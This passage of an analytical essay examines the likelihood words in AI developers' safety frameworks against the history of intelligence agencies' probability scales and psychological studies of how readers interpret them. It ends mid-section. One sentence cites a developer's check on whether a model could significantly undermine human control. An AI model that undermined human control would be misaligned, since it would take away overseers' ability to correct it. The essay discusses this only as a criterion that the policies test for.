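# Likelihood words in AI risk criteria, and what estimative probability practice shows about them

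## What likelihood words do in an AI risk criterion

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangers it watches for in its models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, such as adding safeguards, delaying a release or stopping development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. One example is being able to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon.

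The thresholds are meant to limit risk, which the EU's AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Other industries often put numbers on both, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives some examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

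AI developers mostly don't use numbers for probability, even where they do for severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It uses words like "meaningful" and "significantly" to describe how probable that harm has to be before the company acts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the frameworks against a list of criteria, gave OpenAI 0% on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, and found no probabilities in any of OpenAI's descriptions of specific risks.

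AI developers have decent reasons for using words instead of numbers. Nuclear engineers can often work from records of how frequently components fail. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, points out that AI developers have no such history. The numbers they do use are often expert guesses. Koessler and colleagues support numerical risk limits in principle, but they think current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release on their own. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing.

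But if a likelihood word is flexible enough to cover new models, people can also interpret it to suit themselves, or to suit a company that wants to release a model soon. This problem is familiar in intelligence work. In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" had quite different odds in mind. The question for AI is whether different judges, or the same judge at different times, would reach the same verdict using these words.

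### Four kinds of likelihood word

A likelihood word is any word or phrase in a criterion that indicates how probable, how possible or how much more probable a harm must be. That covers some very different vocabulary, and it helps to sort it into four kinds:

- A probability word places an event on a scale of chance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) permits some deployments if the company judges a model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.
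- A possibility word conveys only that something can happen. OpenAI requires a risk to be "plausible" before tracking it closely, and defines this to mean that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
- A magnitude word gives the size of a change or contribution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
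- A standard-of-conduct word refers the judgment to what a sensible person would foresee or accept. The AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is an example.

A probability word such as "very unlikely" covers a range on the scale from 0 to 1. People can argue about whether that range stops at 1% or at 10%, but nobody who puts the chance at 60% can honestly use the word. "Plausible" has no such limit. It can describe an event with a 60% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, provided that there is some way for the event to come about. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely to occur. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to look mostly at whether a model might cause large-scale harm, and hardly at how likely it was to do so. They argue that this can make thresholds too strict,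 because the harm may never occur if, for example, attackers don't get access to the model or society has built up its defences.

Magnitude words such as "significantly" cause a different problem. They describe the size of a change, so a judge needs a baseline and a way to measure the change from it. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1 in 10,000 without a model and 3 in 10,000 with it. The chance has tripled, but it has risen by only 0.02 percentage points. One judge could call that significant and another could call it trivial without either getting the facts wrong. Judges also have to choose the baseline, which depends on the tools they assume the attacker would have had anyway.

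The standard-of-conduct word "acceptable" is compatible with almost any probability, because the risk sensible people accept depends on what they get in return. Google DeepMind writes that its mitigations should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". On that approach, the company could accept a higher chance of harm from a very useful model than from a useless one.

Real criteria often mix these kinds of words, which can mislead readers. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" contains "likely" but works as a magnitude phrase. An event whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 has become ten times more likely and is still very unlikely. OpenAI applies its framework to any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold for which it has no safeguards report yet. A chance can be placed on a probability scale, but "plausible" doesn't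 specify where. Google DeepMind's description of misuse that "could reasonably" result in large-scale harm combines a possibility word with a standard-of-conduct word and doesn't mention probability.

### Three jobs for the same word

What a likelihood word does also depends on where in the process it sits.

A company first uses a likelihood word when deciding which risks to study at all. OpenAI requires a risk to be "plausible", as well as measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk rejected at this stage may never get a threshold, so a mistake here is probably the hardest to notice later.

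Likelihood words also trigger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. "Critical" is the higher of the two threshold levels in OpenAI's framework. An actual decision about a frontier model therefore depended on a possibility phrase, "cannot rule out".

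The remaining use of these words is to state how much risk a company will tolerate once safeguards are in place. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, uses "acceptable". Under the code, a developer identifies and analyses the risks from a model, then determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds mitigations and assesses the risks again.

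The job matters because the same reading of a word can be strict in one place and lax in another. Here is an invented criterion:

> We add safeguards once it is plausible that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. We release the model once it is plausible that the safeguards will stop that novice.

Suppose two members of the company's safety committee use "plausible" differently. One applies it to any chance above 5%, and the other only to chances of at least 40%. They agree from the test results that there is a 15% chance that the model could guide the novice. The member with the lower threshold considers this plausible and votes for safeguards, while the other votes against. Engineers then build a filter, and both members agree that it has a 15% chance of holding. The member with the lower threshold now votes to release the model, because they find it plausible that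 the filter will hold, and the other objects. Neither has changed what they mean by "plausible", but the lower threshold led to the more cautious vote on safeguards and the less cautious vote on release.

A low bar for a likelihood word is cautious if meeting it leads to restraint, and permissive if meeting it leads to release. Frameworks contain both triggers and permissions. Google DeepMind starts extra assessments once it "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control, so an assessor who is quick to decide that this phrase applies makes the company safer. The company can then find the remaining risk acceptable if dangerous tendencies are "very unlikely", and there the same quickness makes it less safe.

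Magnitude words don't always reverse their effect like this. Anthropic uses "significantly" both in its weapons threshold and in its limit on the risk that should remain afterwards, under which developers should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will *not* become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A judge who reserves "significantly" for very large effects is lax in both cases. The model has to help a great deal before it crosses the threshold, and because the limit is worded with "not", the danger has to grow a great deal before it breaks the limit.

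### Four tests of whether a word constrains anyone

A criterion can sound firm and still leave the person applying it free to decide either way. Four tests help to tell:

- Agreement: informed judges who see the same evidence reach the same verdict.
- Stability: the reading of the word does not drift over time.
- Exclusion: some evidence that people could actually obtain would give the opposite verdict.
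- Checkability: an outsider can tell afterwards whether the company met the criterion.

People writing about AI thresholds ask most directly for agreement between evaluators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Developers concede that they don't yet meet this standard. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" in many cases, and Anthropic warns that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Anthropic would prefer to have third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. Developers would then no longer make that decision themselves, which would be a major benefit, but different third parties might still decide differently.

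Incentives can undermine stability. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong reasons to argue, in hindsight, that a risk was acceptable, and that setting the limit in advance can prevent this. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about the EU code, under which developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to define it beforehand, so they can't loosen it just before a release. This protection is weaker when the limit is a word, because a company can leave "acceptable" in the text for years while changing what it accepts. But Koessler and colleagues also warn that fixing a number gives a company a motive to produce artificially low estimates.

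The risk a criterion allows can also drift when nobody reinterprets its likelihood word. The Frontier Model Forum describes "risk creep", in which several models each add a little risk compared with what is already available, and these additions compound. Suppose a company treats any rise of up to 10% in the chance of an attack as not meaningful, and measures each new model against the previous one. After ten models that each use the full allowance, the chance is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though the company has applied the same standard every time. A fixed baseline would reveal the total increase, but the Forum worries that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others continue with weaker safeguards.

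Possibility words look weakest when a criterion depends on ruling something out. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users might later get out of it. That seems right as engineering, since people do find better ways of prompting models and connecting them to tools. But taken strictly, it means that a failed test never rules anything out, so "cannot rule out" is true of every model. In practice, a committee will decide at some point that a model failed by a wide enough margin, and the phrase doesn't specify that margin. A word that no evidence can contradict at least errs towards caution when it is used in a trigger, but it lets every model through when it is used in a permission.

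Judgments about rare events are hard to check, however they are worded. If a company judges an attack "very unlikely" and no attack comes, the true chance could have been 1% or 20%, since even at 20% there would be no attack four times out of five. If an attack does come, the judgment may still have been right. Outsiders would do better to check the evidence behind the judgment, but how well they can do this depends on how much of it the company publishes, and OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarise its results where it thinks this necessary.

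A criterion can pass one of these tests and fail another. "Plausible", in OpenAI's sense, probably does well on agreement, because most experts who hear a coherent story about an attack will grant that a pathway exists. It does badly on exclusion for the same reason. "Acceptable" is easy to check if it means that a named committee approved the release, since anyone with the minutes can confirm the approval, but another committee might have refused. Numerical limits can also have mixed results. Koessler and colleagues describe a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. That limit won't drift and it clearly excludes some cases, but two competent experts' estimates of the increase could easily differ by more than 0.01%.

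## How intelligence agencies came to fix the meaning of probability words

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies finished a joint estimate of the chance that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had overseen the estimate, said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

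Kent then put the same question to the rest of the board. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 essay for the CIA's journal, he recalls that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The board had gone over the text together and approved it. It was the 29th estimate they had produced, and Kent began to wonder whether they had really agreed on any of the earlier ones. The vague phrase had probably made it easier to sign off. If the board had needed to print a number, the members who answered 20% and 80% would have found out that they disagreed.

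### Kent's table and the poets

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, decided to tie the words to odds. They started with eleven phrases and gave each one a number, but soon abandoned this version. Their evidence was too rough to support such fine distinctions, and readers wouldn't have noticed them anyway. They then began with the numbers instead and used only five steps.

| Phrase | Central chance | Margin either way | Range |
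|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who put the chance of a coup at 15% would have had no phrase for it. Kent also noticed that readers tend to dismiss an event described as "improbable", even though a 30% chance of something important is a serious matter. He advised analysts to use a few more words in such cases.

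Some colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, and a few wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or ignored it. Kent called people like himself "mathematicians" and his more thoughtful opponents "poets", a label he admitted was meant to be slightly rude. One poet told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" because they could use them to suggest odds when the evidence didn't justify "probably". Kent thought this fudged the judgment, and the poets challenged him to write something without fudging.

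Kent conceded one point to the colleagues who opposed fixed meanings. Many readers also interpret probability words loosely, and an analyst who picks a word for its exact place on a scale can't make them read it that way. (Later experiments on published scales have tested this.) After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for winning over colleagues one at a time.

Even the mathematicians disagreed, and "possible" had different official meanings in different kinds of report. Military attachés graded reports from 1 to 5 for truth, with 3 meaning "possibly true". Photo interpreters used "possible" when the evidence made one function of a building more likely than the others, where Kent would have said "probable".

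### "Possible" and "could"

Kent didn't give "possible" a row in his table. In his scheme it covers everything between impossibility and certainty. He wrote that it is possible for any of the ten horses in a race to win, even the one with three legs. He wanted analysts to save the word for important matters whose odds they couldn't estimate at all, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. He warned that the word would stop working as a signal if analysts used it for trivial things.

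Kent's first rule was that nobody should modify "possible", because a phrase like "serious possibility" sounds like a statement of odds but doesn't commit the writer to any. He applied the same rule to "conceivable", "may", "might" and "could", which ruled out "might well" and "barely conceivable". By this standard, OpenAI's "plausible chance" and Google DeepMind's "could reasonably" look like the sort of phrase he wanted to get rid of.

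"Could" was also a problem, because analysts used it both to say that something was possible and to describe a capability. Kent's example was the statement that the Soviets could develop a certain radar, though there was no evidence that they were doing so. He considered the two uses close but not identical. The distinction matters for AI models because a test can show that a model is able to help with an attack without showing anything about how likely the attack is.

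US agencies later moved away from Kent's treatment of these words. From about 2005, the National Intelligence Council printed a box in its joint estimates explaining their vocabulary. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of the agencies' attempts to express uncertainty, reproduces the box. In it, "might" keeps Kent's meaning and marks cases where analysts can't assess the likelihood. But "we cannot rule out" refers to an unlikely or remote event worth mentioning because of its consequences. That gives the phrase a rough upper limit it doesn't have in ordinary English, so an analyst following the box couldn't use it for a 70% chance.

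### What analysts thought the words meant

Kent had polled only his own board. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also from 1964, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Analysts rated the chance that each of 41 expressions conveyed, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. The policy officers got a shorter version. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of people answered within ten points of the most common response and fewer than 20% marked "Not Applicable".

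Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. Another 17 failed, and in the remaining eight cases there was no consensus and at least a fifth of respondents refused to give a number. These are some of the results:

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
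| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| Might | 50 | 66% | 50 | 59% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

Respondents agreed well on what ordinary probability words meant, even though nobody had imposed a scale. They agreed much less on possibility words, and the table probably overstates that agreement. When someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so a follower of Kent who thought "possible" meant anything from 10 to 90 was recorded as answering 50 and counted as agreeing with someone who really meant 50. "Serious possibility" still had no settled meaning 13 years after the Yugoslavia estimate, and the analysts' answers formed two separate peaks.

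Wark also asked about nine expressions of size or time. Of the respondents, 34% said that "significant", as in a significant portion, couldn't be measured, and 36% said the same of "substantial". Among the rest, the most common answer for both words was 20–50%. The question was about a share of a whole, not an increase in risk, so the figures don't carry over directly to AI thresholds. But the respondents were otherwise willing to put numbers on words, and only one of the 303 thought that none of the probability expressions had a suitable number.

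The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that many opponents of numerical definitions hadn't returned the form. His 70% cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. "May" passed with 73% and "might" failed with 66%, though few people could explain the difference between them. But the gap between "probably" and "possibly" is much too large to be explained by the choice of cut-off.

### The 1976 trial of printed percentages

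In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, tried stating probabilities as numbers. Senior defence officials, above all Deputy Secretary Robert Ellsworth, had been complaining about phrases like "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA that May, later credited the idea to Daniel Graham, who had been its director in the 15 months before the trial. Both men thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

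Analysts added a percentage to judgments in some of the agency's short notices, appraisals and longer estimates to show how likely each judgment was to be right. They also added a letter, A, B or C, to show their confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers about the ratings, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages and felt more confident in the judgments because of them, but they had little enthusiasm for the letters. With so few replies, the survey may overstate how popular the percentages were, since readers who didn't care had little reason to respond.

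In July 1976, the DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in its notices. Marchio finds that this continued until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years. The archives don't give a definite reason why it ended, but the main backers had left by then, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. A CIA study from April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found that the experiments with numerical scales had made little impression and that nobody mentioned them as an example to follow.

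Several analysts who took part worried that a percentage made a hunch look more exact than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, blamed a lack of training in some cases, and also the agency's failure to track how often its judgments were right. The failure to track results seems more serious, because without a record neither the analysts nor their readers could find out whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

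### The scales agencies use now

The agencies mostly went back to words, with occasional exceptions such as a 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme that used a five-step numerical scale. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, brought the subject back. The National Intelligence University (NIU) notes that it was one of several estimates that used the language of confidence without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required reviews of whether analysts were expressing uncertainty properly. Officials drafted common standards in 2007 and 2008 but never approved them.

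ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, gave all the US intelligence agencies a common scale. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two parallel sets of seven terms. One set runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and the other from "remote" to "nearly certain". The directive strongly discourages mixing the sets, and analysts who do so must note that corresponding terms mean the same thing.

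Britain and NATO have their own scales. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British one. It was published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the country's analysts. NATO's scale, in *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), has five steps rather than the seven in the others.

| ODNI (US) | PHIA (UK, approximate) | NATO |
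|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% | Highly unlikely, below 10% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | Even chance, 40–60% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 60–90% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | – |
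| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to just under 100% | Highly likely, above 90% |

A fixed scale gives a word the same meaning only among people who use that scale. If analysts in all three systems put the chance of a ceasefire at 42%, the American would write "unlikely", the Briton "realistic possibility" and the NATO analyst "even chance". A reader comparing the three reports would think the analysts disagreed. At 85%, the American would write "very likely", the Briton "highly likely" and the NATO analyst only "likely".

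The scales also differ at their boundaries. The American ranges meet, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges leave gaps of about five points, perhaps because there is little point in arguing over whether a rough judgment is 22% or 24%. But the British scale has no term for an exactly even chance. It also includes the phrase "realistic possibility", and Kent would have objected to putting an adjective in front of "possibility". He might have accepted this phrase because it has a defined range, which "serious possibility" never had.

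All three scales are coarse at low probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance and a 4% chance are both "remote" on the British scale, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. The scales are usually adequate for forecasting coups and ceasefires, but they would be useless for stating the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours.

Both the American and the British rules separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Two analysts might both put the chance of a coup at 10%, one relying on a source among the plotters and the other on newspaper reports. They should use the same probability word, but the second analyst's estimate is more likely to change when new information comes in. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same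 sentence, because someone who read "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily conclude that an attack was unlikely. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex or volatile the situation is.

The American scale appears to be still in force. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, but the amendments it describes concern training and the official who handles complaints about analysis. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive, below a notice that all such policies were under review. PHIA published its current guidance on the British scale in March 2025. The status of NATO's scale is less clear, because one standards catalogue marks the 2016 doctrine as inactive while another still lists NATO's agreement to use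 it as current. NATO may also have changed the ranges in later editions, to which it restricts access.

Analysts may not think about an official scale as they write, even when one is in force. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the ICD 203 framework. The former analyst also notes that analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both ICD 203 terms, so the complaint seems to be that they choose these words without consulting the ranges. The proposed reform would cut the scale's seven steps to four. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, also found that analysts used a wide variety of expressions and that they may use some of the official ones in unofficial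 ways.

### The case for words, and the evidence against it

Agencies that assign numbers to probability words still print the words instead of the numbers. PHIA gives the standard reason, which is that most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Kent had made a similar argument when he discarded his eleven-step table. Words also let analysts give a judgment without choosing an exact figure. Someone who thinks a coup is more likely than not, but has no idea whether the chance is 60% or 75%, can honestly write "likely".

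This argument depends on the extra detail in a numerical estimate being mostly noise. If it is, rounding the estimate into one of a few verbal categories should not make it less accurate, and might even help. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in a 2018 paper, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded each to a value representing its verbal category. They did this with several sets of categories, including the ones recommended to US analysts, and scored the original and rounded forecasts against what had happened.

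The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Rounding forecasts close to 0% or 100% accounted for only part of this loss, which didn't depend on short time horizons or a particular scoring method.

A standard measure for this kind of test is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a forecaster gives many events a chance *p*, and that a share *p* of them do happen. If someone replaces *p* with a rounded value *q*, the average score becomes:

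*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the score without rounding, and the second is the penalty. For example, a forecast of 56% counts as "likely" under ICD 203. The middle of that range is 67.5%, so the penalty is 0.115², or about 0.013. The score without rounding was about 0.246, so rounding makes it roughly 5% worse. A forecast already in the middle of the range has no penalty. But if the forecaster's numbers had been noise, the events given 56% would have happened about as often as those given 75%, and rounding would not have worsened the score on average.

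The result is strong evidence that numbers are not always false precision in world politics. It is weaker evidence for judgments about rare disasters, because tournament questions have clear answers that arrive fairly soon, and forecasters can learn from them. Nobody has a comparable record for estimates of whether an AI model will help to cause a catastrophe. Friedman and colleagues also measured only how much information the numbers contained, so a minister who reads "56%" could still put too much faith in it.

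An analyst who can't choose between 60% and 75% can give that range. Doing so is about as honest as writing "likely", and it rules out more probabilities.

### Scoring the analysts

The Soviet bloc didn't invade Yugoslavia in 1951, but nobody can use that fact to grade the estimate, because "serious possibility" had meant 20% to one board member and 80% to another. If the phrase had stood for a known range, the estimate could at least have been graded as one forecast among many. ODNI's ICD 203 says that one purpose of clear judgments is to let people assess their accuracy later. PHIA's 2025 standards call for judgments that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The timeframe matters as much as the probability word, because if a coup is judged "likely" with no end date, there is never a point at which its absence counts against the judgment.

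A single forecast is little evidence of an analyst's accuracy, so scorers group many forecasts that gave the same probability and count how many came true. If an analyst calls 100 events "very unlikely" and 40 of them happen, the analyst has misjudged them or misused the term. This method doesn't work for a harm so rare that no forecast of it has ever come true, but intelligence analysts make many forecasts about more ordinary events.

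In a 2014 paper, *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, which they could do because analysts had assigned them numerical probabilities. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, in that events they considered likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. They were more underconfident in difficult forecasts and in those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of this underconfidence by adjusting the probabilities.

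## Whether published scales change how people read the words

Kent conceded that defining the words for analysts doesn't settle how readers understand them. Psychologists have since tested how much a published scale helps, mostly by giving people one and checking how far their interpretations move towards it.

### Measuring what a word means to a reader

The simplest method is to show someone the word "likely" and ask for a single best estimate of the probability it conveys. Many studies also ask for the lowest and highest probabilities the word could mean. Suppose one reader answers 70%, with a lowest value of 55% and a highest of 90%. Another also answers 70% but would accept anything from 40% to 100%. The word rules out much less for the second reader, even though their best estimates are the same.

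A membership function describes a word's meaning in more detail by scoring how well each probability fits the word. A score of 0 means the probability is definitely not what the word means, 1 means it definitely is, and scores in between mean it fits to some degree. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) used these functions in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*.

For the reader who answered 55%, 70% and 90%, 70% scores 1 for "likely", while 55% and 90% score 0. If the score changes in a straight line between those points, 60% scores about 0.33 because it is a third of the way from 55% to 70%, and 80% scores 0.5 because it is halfway between 70% and 90%. Researchers can average these triangular curves over many readers for both "likely" and "very likely". The point where the two averaged curves cross is a natural boundary between the words, since readers as a group find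 both equally suitable there. The straight lines are a shortcut, and some researchers instead ask people to rate how well the word fits 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.

The choice of method for measuring what these words mean to people probably doesn't matter much. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, measured 18 expressions in three ways and got very similar results.

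### Typical readings of "likely", "possible" and "unlikely"

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 papers published between 1967 and 2018, most of them based on surveys of students or medical staff. Their averages for 35 expressions ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". Taken literally, "impossible" means 0%, so some people seem to interpret even the clearest words oddly.

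Vogel and colleagues describe the averages as a consensus across studies, but that seems to overstate the agreement. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the averages differed significantly between studies. Even where averages match, individual readers can interpret a word very differently. Vogel and colleagues mention earlier research in which people's numbers for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

Professional analysts also vary a lot. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reported membership functions for small groups of Canadian and British intelligence analysts. The best-fitting probability for "likely" averaged 69% among the Canadians and 74% among the British, and for "unlikely" it averaged 31% and 28%. The standard deviations, which show how far answers typically fall from the average, were 25 and 20 points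 for "likely" and 29 and 28 points for "unlikely". With a spread that wide, one analyst could plausibly read "likely" as 50% and another as 90%.

"Possible" is harder to match to a number, as Wark's survey had already found. Vogel and colleagues found an average of 50% for "perhaps", which has a similar meaning, and 62% for "reasonably possible". As in Wark's survey, some answers near 50% may come from people who think the word covers nearly the whole scale.

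The probabilities people give to opposite phrases don't always add up to 100% either. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to put probabilities on 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. An agency therefore can't work out how readers understand "unlikely" by subtracting their number for "likely" from 100%.

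### Four ways of showing readers the American scale

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ICD 203 on 924 members of the public, just over half of them from Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two sentences. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probabilities they thought its authors had in mind.

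The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats:

- Control: the sentence alone, with no guidance.
- Table: the sentence with a link that opened the ICD 203 scale in a separate window or tab.
- Tooltip: the sentence with a numerical range that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the probability word.
- Brackets: the sentence with the range printed beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

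Wintle and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of percentage points that a participant's range shared with the official range by the number the two ranges covered together. If someone read "very unlikely" as 1–15%, for example, that range and the official 5–20% share 10 points and together cover 19, so the agreement is 10/19, or about 53%.

The average overlap was 32% in the control group and 66% with brackets. The table and the tooltip hardly helped, at 39% and 40%.

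One reason is that many people didn't consult the guidance. Only 47% of those with the link to the table ever opened it, on average for two of the eight sentences. A similar share (46%) said they had used the tooltip. Among people who had used the guidance at least once, overlap rose to 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip, though these people may have been more careful readers to begin with. Even those who opened the table answered most of the questions without checking it, so the 44% doesn't show how well a table works for someone who consults it every time.

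Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, criticised the overlap measure that Wintle and colleagues used to score answers because it penalises people for being precise. A participant who reads "likely" as 60–75% is entirely within the official range of 55–80%, but scores only 15/25, or 60%. An analyst who writes "likely" means that the chance lies somewhere in the official range, not necessarily that every value in it is credible.

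They reanalysed the data using the share of each participant's range that fell inside the official one, so a reading of 60–75% scored 100%. They also left out 190 responses whose lowest estimate was above the highest, which Wintle and colleagues had rearranged. They stopped counting some missing answers as zeros.

| Format | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
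|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Mandel and Irwin's measure raised every score, but brackets still beat the control by 31 points, compared with 34 before. The table's advantage was 9 points instead of 7. The new measure has its own bias towards narrow answers, so someone who says that "likely" means exactly 70% gets full marks. The result for brackets still looks solid, because the two measures treat precision in opposite ways and both put brackets far ahead.

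Without guidance, participants' readings look closer to the official meanings when judged by their best estimates, 59% of which fell inside the official range. But 18% still fell outside it when the range was printed next to the word. Some participants may have disagreed with the official meaning or not been paying attention.

### The climate panel's scale

Much of the earlier evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its scale defines "likely" as above 66%, "very likely" as above 90%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

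For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, who read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities its authors had meant. A control group got no guidance. Another group saw the panel's table and could reopen it at any time. The remaining participants saw numbers beside the word in every sentence, either the panel's full ranges or narrower ones.

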